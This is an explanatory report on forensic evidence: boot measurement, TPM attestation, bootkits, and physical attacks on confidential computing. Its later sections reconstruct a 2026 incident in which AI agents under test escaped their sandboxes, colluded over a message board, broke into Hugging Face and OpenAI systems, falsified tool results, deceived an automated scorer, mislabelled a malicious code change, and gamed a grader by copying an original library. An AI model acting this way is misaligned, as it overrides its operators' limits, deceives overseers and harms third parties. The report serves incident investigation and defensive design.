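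Whereas Secure Boot blocks start-up code without an accepted signature, measured boot lets anything run but keeps a record of it.

### A boot with one replaced component

Suppose a machine starts its firmware, then a boot loader, then the kernel, and all three measurements go into one register. The correct hashes are *F*, *L* and *K*, but an intruder has replaced the loader with a malicious one whose hash is *X*.

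| Component just measured | Expected value | Value with the replaced loader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware | *P*₁ = H(0 ‖ *F*) | *P*₁ |
| Loader | *P*₂ = H(*P*₁ ‖ *L*) | *Q*₂ = H(*P*₁ ‖ *X*) |
| Kernel | *P*₃ = H(*P*₂ ‖ *K*) | *Q*₃ = H(*Q*₂ ‖ *K*) |

The genuine firmware measured the malicious loader before starting it, so *X* is already in the register when the loader gains control. The loader can falsify later measurements, for example by loading an altered kernel and extending the register with *K*, but it can't remove *X*.

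To restore the expected value, the intruder would need to find a measurement *m* for which H(*Q*₃ ‖ *m*) equals *P*₃, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts with SHA-256. Adding the genuine loader's hash afterwards doesn't help, because the result depends on the order of the measurements. Restarting the machine sets the register back to zero, but then the firmware measures the loader again.

Editing the event log doesn't help the intruder either. If the edited log lists *F*, *L* and *K*, the value computed from it is *P*₃, which doesn't match the *Q*₃ in the register. An accurate log lists *X*, a loader that nobody approved.

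The intruder can put the genuine loader back before a restart. After the restart, the register will show the expected value because the malicious loader is no longer running. An investigator who checks the register only then will find no trace of the malicious loader.

The weak point is the code that makes the first measurement, because nothing measures that code. An intruder who alters it can make it extend the register with the expected hashes, whatever the machine loads. Fedorkow and colleagues note that the TPM can't guard against this. Manufacturers have to protect the first code in other ways, such as by making it unchangeable or accepting only signed updates.

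### Checking the statement from another machine

An intruder who controls the operating system could simply invent register values and send them to whoever asks. The TPM therefore signs the values itself. The exchange has four steps:

1. The verifier, a separate machine, sends a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce. The result is called a quote.
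3. The device sends back the quote and its event log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recomputes the registers from the log, and compares the log entries with a list of approved hashes, usually from the manufacturer.

Without the nonce, an intruder could save a quote on Monday, break in on Tuesday, and answer every later request with Monday's quote, which would still have a valid signature. The nonce makes this detectable because the old quote contains the wrong number.

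A compromised device could also pass the request to an honest device of the same model and return that device's quote, which would contain the right nonce. To prevent this, Fedorkow and colleagues require the manufacturer to certify two keys for each device, with the same serial number on both certificates. One key proves which device the verifier is connected to, and the other signs the quote. If the serial numbers differ, the quote came from another machine.

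The verifier must be outside the trust domain of the device it checks, or an intruder could change the list of approved hashes or the verdict. The list must also be updated whenever the software is, or the verifier will raise an alarm after every update. The verifier also relies on the source of the list. If someone slips malicious code into the manufacturer's software before release, the list will include the hash of the compromised software.

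A TPM also needs physical protection, because a thief who moves it from a genuine device to a counterfeit one may leave a verifier unable to tell the two apart.

### Measuring programs after Linux has started

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can measure programs that start after the kernel. Before the kernel runs a program, IMA hashes the program's file, adds the hash to a list and extends a PCR, normally number 10. Depending on its settings, it can also measure libraries, kernel modules and other files.

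If an intruder runs a hacking tool and then deletes it, the list still contains the tool's hash, which an investigator can compare with the hashes of known tools. If the intruder removes that entry or cuts off the end of the list, the remaining entries no longer match the register.

Programs on a running system are harder to verify than start-up code. Firmware and loaders start in a fixed order, so each version has one correct register value. Other programs start in varying order, and just ten of them can produce 10!, or 3,628,800, different values. The verifier therefore has to go through the whole list of files, which may contain thousands. Since it can't confirm any entry without all the others, Fedorkow and colleagues suggest recording rare, important events in a separate register from routine ones.

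IMA measures a file when the program loads, so it doesn't detect an intruder who subverts the program later without touching the file. Suppose IMA measures a web server at 02:00. At 02:10 an attacker exploits a buffer overflow, like the one Peisert's group suspected in their unexplained break-in, and the server starts running the attacker's instructions. A quote at 02:15 will have the same values as one from an uncompromised server. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checks of running programs out of their scheme and describe them as a problem many researchers are still working on.

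A program's hash also doesn't show what instructions the program reads from elsewhere. A Python interpreter has the same hash whichever script it runs, and a script that arrives over the network may never be saved as a file that IMA measures.

An intruder who takes over the kernel can also stop IMA from measuring anything more, or make it record the hashes of harmless files. The measurements already in the register remain, so IMA, like a forward-secure log, protects only the part of the record made before the takeover.

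### BlackLotus

BlackLotus is a bootkit, malware that runs before the operating system starts. Criminals had been selling it for $5,000 since at least October 2022. *BlackLotus Malware Hijacks Windows Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2023) quotes an analysis that the security company ESET published in March 2023. ESET described BlackLotus as the first publicly known bootkit to get past Secure Boot, and it worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines. It exploited a flaw, nicknamed Baton Drop, that Microsoft had already fixed. The fix did not help much because the older, flawed start-up files still had valid signatures, so the firmware accepted them.

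An intruder needs administrator rights or physical access to install BlackLotus. They gain control from the moment the machine starts, which lets BlackLotus turn off the antivirus program and other defences. In April 2023 Microsoft published guidance based on its examination of infected machines, and listed several traces that BlackLotus had left:

- Files on the boot partition, the part of the disk that holds start-up software, had newer dates than the files around them. BlackLotus locked its own files against deletion, so an attempt to compute their hashes produced an error.
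- The installer deleted its temporary files but left their folder behind, and investigators could still find evidence of the deleted files.
- A Windows setting that protects the kernel had changed to "off".
- The event logs showed that the antivirus program had stopped unexpectedly.
- The Windows login program, which has little reason to contact the internet, had made outgoing web connections.
- The measured boot logs contained two start-up components that were missing from the logs of earlier starts.

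Microsoft warns that many of these traces are weak evidence alone and more significant together. Even without an intruder, antivirus programs crash and updates change dates on the boot partition. The intruder could also have altered most of the traces, and a more careful author would have deleted the folder and changed the dates. The lock exposed BlackLotus much as hiding exposed the rootkits in the GhostBuster tests.

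The measured boot logs are the most interesting item because the machine recorded the malicious components before they ran. Windows keeps one log for each start, so an investigator can see roughly when the new components appeared. But the saved logs are ordinary files, which an administrator can edit. Microsoft's guidance is to compare the logs with one another, which works if the malware has not edited them. To catch malware that has, the investigator would have to compare the latest log with a quote from the TPM. The investigator can check the logs of earlier starts this way only if a verifier saved quotes at the time, because the TPM's registers have since gone back to zero.

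BlackLotus also turned off BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption. Microsoft describes this as a way to avoid tamper protection. BitLocker can be set up so that the TPM releases the disk key only when its registers hold the expected values. If BitLocker had stayed on with that setup, the changed start-up files would have made Windows ask for a recovery key, which might have made the owner suspicious.

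### Newer boot malware

Later malware has also relied on old signed files. In September 2025 The Hacker News reported that the HybridPetya ransomware could bypass Secure Boot through a different flaw. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identified 11 vulnerable versions of the shim, a small boot loader that Microsoft signs so that other operating systems can start under Secure Boot. Attackers could bypass Secure Boot by exploiting flaws in these versions that had been known for a decade.

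In October 2026 the security company Kaspersky described BlackX, a bootkit that intruders had used early that year against diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) notes that BlackX resembles BlackLotus, and both use the same flaw from 2022. According to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026), Kaspersky suspects APT41, a group linked to the Chinese state. The intruders first obtained administrator rights, but Kaspersky could not determine how.

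BlackX worked on updated machines because installing the update doesn't make the firmware reject the old files. An administrator also has to add the certificate used to sign them to a list of forbidden certificates, and Kaspersky believes the attackers counted on few organisations having done so. The certificate expired on 19 October 2026, but the firmware still accepts files signed with it unless it is on that list.

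Measured boot can reveal an old loader that still has a valid signature. The signature shows only that Microsoft approved the file at some time, whereas the hash recorded by measured boot identifies the exact version. A verifier that knows which loader the machine should have would notice the difference. The organisation would have to collect quotes and maintain a list of approved hashes, which is probably more work than adding one certificate to a list.

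### Keeping out the host's administrator

A TPM helps a machine's owner find out what software the machine loaded. A customer who rents a virtual machine may also want protection from the cloud provider's administrators. Confidential virtual machines are meant to provide this through isolation that Wilke (2025) describes as locking out even the infrastructure's operator.

The two main technologies for confidential virtual machines are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't read, and measures the virtual machine's initial contents. It then signs a report containing that measurement, much like a TPM quote. The customer checks the report before sending the virtual machine any secrets, such as the key to its disk. An older Intel technology, SGX, protects part of a single program in a similar way.

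The host's administrator cannot read or alter a log inside a confidential virtual machine, but can still stop new entries from reaching a collector by switching off the machine or blocking its network traffic.

If every firmware version used the same signing key, the host's administrator could load an outdated version with a known flaw, steal the key, and sign reports claiming that the firmware was current. AMD therefore gives each version its own key and derives the keys with a one-way hash function, so old firmware can't compute a newer version's key. Schneier and Kelsey's logs apply the same principle in the opposite direction, so a thief can compute later keys but not earlier ones.

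Most AI models run on graphics processors, or GPUs, and a confidential virtual machine would do little to protect them if it sent their data to an ordinary GPU. NVIDIA's H100, which Unmitigated Risk lists among the developments of 2023, can encrypt its traffic with the virtual machine and sign a report about its identity and firmware. The report shows that a genuine GPU was in its protected mode, but does not by itself identify the model that ran on the GPU or show what the model produced.

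The customer normally receives the GPU's report through the confidential virtual machine, which is supposed to confirm that this GPU is the one doing the work. If someone can forge the virtual machine's report, the GPU's report also loses much of its value.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

Confidential computing encrypts memory, but Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) points out that the technology was never designed to stop physical attacks, such as those by someone who opens the server. Several groups of researchers have shown that such attacks are cheap.

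In 2024, researchers broke SEV-SNP's protection against altered memory with an attack called BadRAM, using about $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. AMD acknowledges in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* that control of the kernel is enough if the manufacturer left the memory modules unlocked, which violates the standard. On such a server, the host's administrator could have carried out the attack without opening the case. AMD rated the problem as medium severity and released firmware updates. Intel's SGX prevented the researchers from changing data but let them observe where programs wrote it.

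Some of the same researchers published Battering RAM in 2025. KU Leuven, where several of them are based, says their device costs under 50 euros and the attacker needs limited access to the server's motherboard. The attack bypasses the fixes for BadRAM and affects both Intel and AMD. At about the same time, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, which reads SGX's encrypted memory traffic.

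Both of those attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. In October 2025 the WireTap team extended its work to the current type, DDR5 (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). Earlier research had put the cost of observing memory traffic at around $170,000, but the team did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. They also needed control of the host's kernel, which a server's owner already has.

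Chuang and colleagues obtained the key that authenticates attestation reports on fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign any report they liked. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a forged report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. Chuang and colleagues also presented the genuine report of an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own, then ran AI software without any protection. They took signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors.

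| Attack | Access needed | Cost | Reply from the manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Physical access, or only control of the kernel with some memory modules | About $10 | AMD released firmware updates |
| Battering RAM | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Intel and AMD: outside what the technology is meant to resist |
| WireTap | Physical access to an Intel server with DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Intel: the same |
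| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the host's kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: the same |

Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research doesn't change its position on physical attacks. It also told the researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to Battering RAM, that it plans no mitigation. But for another physical attack, which AMD also places outside the scope of SEV-SNP, its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* does list updates, dated 2 December 2025.

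The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a large cloud provider to guard its buildings but worries about a stolen administrator password. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. The position is much less reassuring for a customer who wants protection from the machine's owner. Chuang and colleagues give the example of blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own server if it presents a valid attestation report. Some of these networks are now adding checks that a processor is in a known data centre, which means relying on that data centre's operator again.

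Physical access is also a risk to some tamper-evident logs. Custos, for example, keeps its signing key in a protected part of the processor, and someone who can open the server may now be able to obtain a key like that for less than $1,000.

### An attack that needs only software

The most relevant result for an intruder with administrator rights came in May 2026. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract a secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The processor derives the signing keys for its firmware versions from this secret. Anyone who has it should be able to sign a report that lists the latest firmware, whatever is actually running, so having a separate key for each version no longer helps.

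The researchers demonstrated this only on the first generation, EPYC Milan, so it is weak evidence about newer processors. But investigators can no longer assume that only people inside the data centre can forge a report from a Milan server. Such a report therefore deserves more caution than one from a newer model.

Once someone has stolen an attestation key, investigators may be unable to tell forged reports from genuine ones, because the processor goes on signing genuine reports with the same key. Microsoft could pick out Storm-0558's forged tokens because it had stopped using the stolen key.

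### What a quote tells an investigator

Suppose a log collector restarts at 01:00 and loads the approved log program. A verifier requests a quote at 01:05, and it shows the approved software. At 02:12 an intruder exploits a flaw in the running program and makes it discard certain entries. A second quote at 03:05 still shows the approved software, because it reflects what the collector loaded at 01:00.

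If the intruder had instead installed a bootkit and restarted the collector at 02:30, the second quote would contain different values. The investigator would know that the collector had restarted with unapproved software between 01:05 and 03:05, and could stop relying on anything it recorded after 01:05. Quotes from current TPMs also include a restart count, which reveals an unexpected restart even if the software is unchanged.

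A quote therefore provides evidence of which device made a record and what software that device started with. This can answer a claim in court that the collector had been swapped for another device or was running doctored software at startup. It does not show that the device remained free of tampering afterwards. Frequent restarts limit the problem, because an intruder who changed only the contents of memory has to break in again after each one.

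Quotes also have to be collected before an investigation needs them. An investigator can't obtain a quote for last month, because the registers hold only what the machine has measured since its last restart. But if the verifier saved last month's quotes, nonces and event logs where the intruder couldn't reach them, the investigator can still check the signatures.

Even a perfect quote doesn't show that the approved software works correctly. If the approved logging program has a bug that drops one entry in a hundred, or never had a rule for the event in question, its hash will still match.

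## How were the actions of AI agents with administrator access reconstructed?

Attestation can show which software a machine started, but not what anyone then did with it. If an AI agent used the machine, investigators may be able to find out what it did from its transcript, the record of its inputs, visible reasoning, tool calls and results. An AI model only produces output such as text, so a program called a harness runs it as an agent, passes it inputs and carries out its tool calls, such as requests to run a command or open a web page.

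Suppose an agent asks for a list of the files in a folder. The harness sends the command to the machine the agent is working on, receives the list, passes it to the model and adds the command and the list to the transcript. If the harness stores the transcript on another machine, the agent can't use its administrator rights on the working machine to edit it. But the list comes from a machine the agent controls, so it may be false, like a message that a compromised server sends to a collector.

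If the harness runs on the same machine as the agent's commands, the transcript may be an ordinary file on that machine. Researchers found in September 2026 that many agents running on a user's computer can alter their own transcripts.

### The rights the agents gained

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open internet access. But the sandboxes shared a package server, which supplies software for agents to install. The agents used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

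In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained root access on at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers. The report calls this access administrator-equivalent but elsewhere describes it as read-only.

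The agents gained extensive rights inside OpenAI too. They became administrators of the package server on 26 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and again on 13 July, after OpenAI replaced the server. On 19 July, agents in other test runs took control of one of OpenAI's clusters.

### What Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used a language model to sort its security alerts, and that several alerts together revealed the break-in. Most of the agents ran a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use, but Hugging Face still didn't know which model had powered them when it published the disclosure on 16 July. It thought the attacker might have been using a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

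Much of the evidence came from a third-party sandbox, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented and the agents had taken over as a base for the attack. According to the summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox while stopping the intrusion. It then worked out which commands the agents had run and matched them with its own platform logs.

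The reconstruction produced a list of 17,613 actions, according to Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The first action took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

The agents had root access inside the rented sandbox. If the sandbox also stored the logs, the agents could have deleted them, and the logs survived because the agents left them alone, as the intruder did with the command history on Peisert's supercomputer. Hugging Face's platform logs make the reconstruction more reliable, because a false entry in the sandbox logs would have had no matching entry in the platform logs.

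The total is easy to misread as the number of things the agents did inside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

| Date | Actions recovered | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. The 4,914 actions from the first two days were therefore preparation, much of it on other people's systems. Hugging Face retrieved only some of the sandbox logs, so the agents probably took more actions than the list contains.

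### Models that refused to read the evidence

A person who spent one minute on each of the 17,613 actions would need more than seven 40-hour weeks. Hugging Face therefore wanted to use AI models to analyse the log, and first tried leading models hosted by other companies. Those models' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and according to Hugging Face, the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

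The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. The model helped build the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It also decoded most of the agents' encrypted code. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

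Wijk and colleagues had the same problem inside OpenAI. Safeguards against hacking interfered with their analysis until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards. An investigator elsewhere may not be able to get such a model during an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises organisations not to assume that their investigation tools will work on real attack material. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a model for in-house use before an incident.

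### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any OpenAI data. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents.

Two days later an alert led OpenAI to investigate its test environment. Its staff found that agents had stored files in an account on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They found credentials for Hugging Face among files preserved from that account. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

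Hugging Face then reported that its evidence contained two more matches, the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same account at Organization 1.

The strongest of these matches is the name of an internal OpenAI server, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use it. The other two are weaker. The agents had found the password to the Organization 1 account in a public archive, so someone else could have used the account too, and stolen credentials can pass from one intruder to another. Together, the three matches leave little doubt about the connection, which the transcripts later confirmed.

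OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's detailed report (Fortune, 2026), so the published accounts are less independent than the investigations were. Where the companies agree on a later detail, they may not have each established it separately.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' visible reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

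They checked the two sets of records against each other by picking 100 of the board's messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but contained only a little over 90% of that activity. One reason for the gap is that an agent's container sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript but left the agent's messages on the board.

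Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about what else limited them:

- OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July and nothing about the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the name of the main message board. Agents that communicated only in other places would be missing.
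- The transcripts gave times for the start and end of each run but not for individual actions. The investigators estimated the rest and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI found exact times.
- They couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says so.

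They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The greatest weakness was probably the analysis. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

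GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case of it lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed. Using a different company's model for part of the work would have helped check GPT-5.6 Sol's account of the transcripts.

### Did the agents falsify their transcripts?

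Both reports say that agents tried to tamper with records of their actions to hide from the automated scorer that they had cheated on the test. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw.

Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they evaluated. All the cases they recognised were small tests and easy to spot. Agents also edited log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism recorded. The investigators found no transcript that an agent had changed afterwards, though they could not rule it out.

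The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed an entry after the harness had recorded it, or if its graders and monitors used different logs from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received. But if OpenAI's statement covers both those transcripts and false results, the 96 cases contradict it. The two reports don't establish which is true, because Wijk and colleagues published theirs without having seen OpenAI's, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

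The 7% figure is probably too low, because the AI agents that searched for false results missed several cases, including one involving the agent that had started the message board. Subtler falsification would also be harder to find.

A safely stored transcript can still contain false results. In this case, the transcripts also showed the agents preparing to produce them, so a reader could tell from which point to distrust the results.

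The message board may not be fully reliable either. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran the package server. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the board significantly, because they saw several failed attempts to edit or delete messages and no successful ones. However, they had no transcripts from 19 July.

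### What the agents were looking for

Transcripts can provide evidence of motive, which ordinary logs rarely contain. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning and concluded that most of them wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could deceive it.

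The investigators based this partly on 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of these agents, and solutions or other agents' transcripts were the main motive for about 30%. The percentages are rough because AI models classified the motives and the investigators did not check the results closely. Many agents mentioned both motives. An agent that downloads a private dataset could have either motive, so Hugging Face's logs could not have shown which one it had.

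The reasoning also shows that the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of starting the message board, and could have submitted them.

Visible reasoning is still the model's own account and may be incomplete or misleading. There is some reason to take it seriously here, because the agents tried to disguise their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" An agent that expected investigators to read its reasoning might write something different.

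### The agent's description and the outside record

An agent's description of its actions can differ sharply from the actions themselves. On 13 July an agent used a stolen credential to propose a change to Hugging Face's private source code, and labelled the proposal as temporary network diagnostics. According to OpenAI's report, the change made Hugging Face's automated testing system send a signal over the network, and nobody merged the change into the real code. Wijk and colleagues consider the label deceptive. An investigator who relied on the list of proposed changes would have seen only what looked like routine maintenance.

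The first AI analyst to describe this episode did not make clear that the proposal was malicious. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the agent could have believed it had the owner's permission. Wijk and colleagues found the error by reviewing the episode again. Investigators who use AI to summarise transcripts therefore need to check any important finding against the recorded actions.

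Two other cases come from OpenAI's training of the model. In one, the task was to publish a post on a practice social media site and make its "updated" time read noon on 22 April 2025. The site had no function for setting the time, so the agent gave itself root access and changed it. Anyone who examined only the site would have found an ordinary post with a false date and nothing in it to suggest how the date was set. The transcript recorded what the agent had done.

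In the other case, the agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original, but it obtained the original and submitted an exact copy. The grader assessed the submission and not how the agent had obtained it, so it rewarded the agent. OpenAI discovered both cases when it investigated the Hugging Face incident and reviewed old transcripts, where the evidence had been available since the training runs.

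### Evidence on public websites

On 25 September, outside researchers published evidence that anyone could have collected. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes almost a million web addresses that the agents had created, mainly through a link-shortening service. The addresses held fragments of the agents' code.

Three of the researchers ran a small company whose product OpenAI's agents had tried to use in June. They learned of this on 11 September, searched public records for other signs of the agents, and found a chain of short links. Each link contained one fragment and the address of the next. Over two weeks they scanned millions of links and put together more than 80,000 pieces of code, some of which were encrypted with keys that appeared only in other chains.

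Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners but not about this list, which had stayed public for more than two months. The company confirmed that the code matched its own findings and said it already had the same material. If so, the list added little to what Hugging Face knew about the attack, but it let outsiders check those findings without relying on either company. The list also contained credentials, which Hugging Face had revoked in July.

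The agents had tried to delete evidence of their actions, but these links survived. The agents are not known to have had more than an ordinary user's rights over the link-shortening service, which fits the working hypothesis. The transcripts also survived, which fits the hypothesis too, because OpenAI recorded them outside the agents' containers. The package server's storage, however, survived even though the agents had been the server's administrators.

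### Missing evidence and unused evidence

Some evidence is missing or unavailable. Container resets removed parts of transcripts, Hugging Face recovered only some of the sandbox logs, and a few agents exchanged files in places nobody has fully searched. Wijk and colleagues couldn't explain why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time early on 12 July. OpenAI may have records that would explain it.

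At least some of the messages from before 6 July seem to have survived, although the outside investigators never saw them. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that replacing the package server had erased those messages. But OpenAI wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old server's storage, and its timeline includes a message from 12 May.

More and better logs might have filled these gaps, but they would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI already had several warnings:

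| Date | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network led staff to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after the package server failed led staff to an intruder with administrator rights over it | Took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked credentials; resumed testing on 7 July |
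| 19 July | An alert reported unusual requests from accounts connected with the package server | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. The first alert came later, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. The response on 5 July was more serious, but the managers responsible for security incidents did not realise what the messages between agents meant. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

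When the alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, the attack on Hugging Face was over, but another was under way inside OpenAI. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any attempt to use these credentials against the tool. Even if an agent had used them to disable the sensors, the first alert would already have reached the staff.

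OpenAI says its current system, which uses AI to monitor agents' reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after it knew what to look for, but it is plausible because many agents wrote openly that they were going beyond their task. Even after an alert, staff would still have had to stop the test, and on 27 June they had decided not to.

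The agents could have told a human about the others' behaviour, but Wijk and colleagues found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered doing so, and none of those agents did.

Hugging Face may also have had a warning that it could have acted on sooner. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that alerts had been slower to reach someone at weekends, although the company didn't say in its disclosure how long any alert waited.

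Responders also missed evidence inside OpenAI that agents later found. During the attack, agents had left signing keys and code in an area of the package server that could be read without logging in. On 19 July, agents running a different model came across this material and used it to regain administrator access.

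## What should deployments of AI agents copy?

An AI agent with administrator rights is more like an insider than an intruder, because its operator gives it those rights deliberately. It may be able to alter its own transcript. But before the agent starts work, the operator decides where to store the transcript, and can choose a place where the agent can't alter it.

In an invented but ordinary accident, a coding agent has root on a build server, the machine that turns a company's source code into finished programs. At 14:00 a developer asks the agent to fix a build that failed because the company had run out of cloud storage. The agent reads a settings file that lists the company's databases, writes a clean-up script at 14:06:40, and runs it at 14:07:10. At 14:07:12 the script uses a key stored on the server to delete the company's customer database through the cloud control plane. At 14:07:20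 it deletes a folder of old files, including the agent's transcript.

The company wants to know which agent or person deleted the database, on whose instructions, and whether the loss of the transcript was an accident. The earlier cases suggest a design with six parts:

1. A recorder on a separate machine, which stores everything that passes between the harness and the model, and every tool call on its way to the build server.
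2. A separate identity for each agent.
3. Write-once storage under separate administrators, which receives each entry before the agent can act on it.
4. Network and control-plane records that the agent has no rights over.
5. Remote attestation of the recorder.
6. A routine comparison of all these records.

### Where to put the recorder

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's model to an untrusted user and its harness to a kernel. Operating systems normally stop ordinary users from editing the system log, but most of the agents in the study keep a simple log file that the agent's own tools can overwrite. In attacks on four popular open-source agents, log tampering succeeded on three within three attempts.

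To find out whether an attack had worked, the researchers ran each agent in a virtual machine and watched it from the kernel with eBPF instead of relying on the agent's logs. They had to follow more than the agent's own process, because an agent can ask another program to start a container, and the monitor would otherwise miss what happens inside. An eBPF monitor would be a useful extra source of evidence on the build server, but an agent with root could switch it off.

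The harness should therefore run on a different machine from the agent's commands, and a recorder should store data at two points. At the model interface, it stores the model's inputs and outputs. At the tool gateway, a program that every tool call has to pass through, it stores each call before the build server carries it out. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that permissions should also be checked at the tool call, because that is when a model's plan becomes an action.

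The gateway can wait until the storage confirms that it has the entry, much as HardLog pauses a computer before risky events. In the example, the record of the order to run the script would then be safe before the script started. The wait would hardly matter, since a model often takes seconds to produce its next step.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a prototype for disputes like this one and cites a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a production database. Each entry in the prototype's log records the action the model proposed, the rules that checked it, any human approval, the exact command, its effects, the material the agent had consulted, the software versions, and any other agent that had delegated the task.

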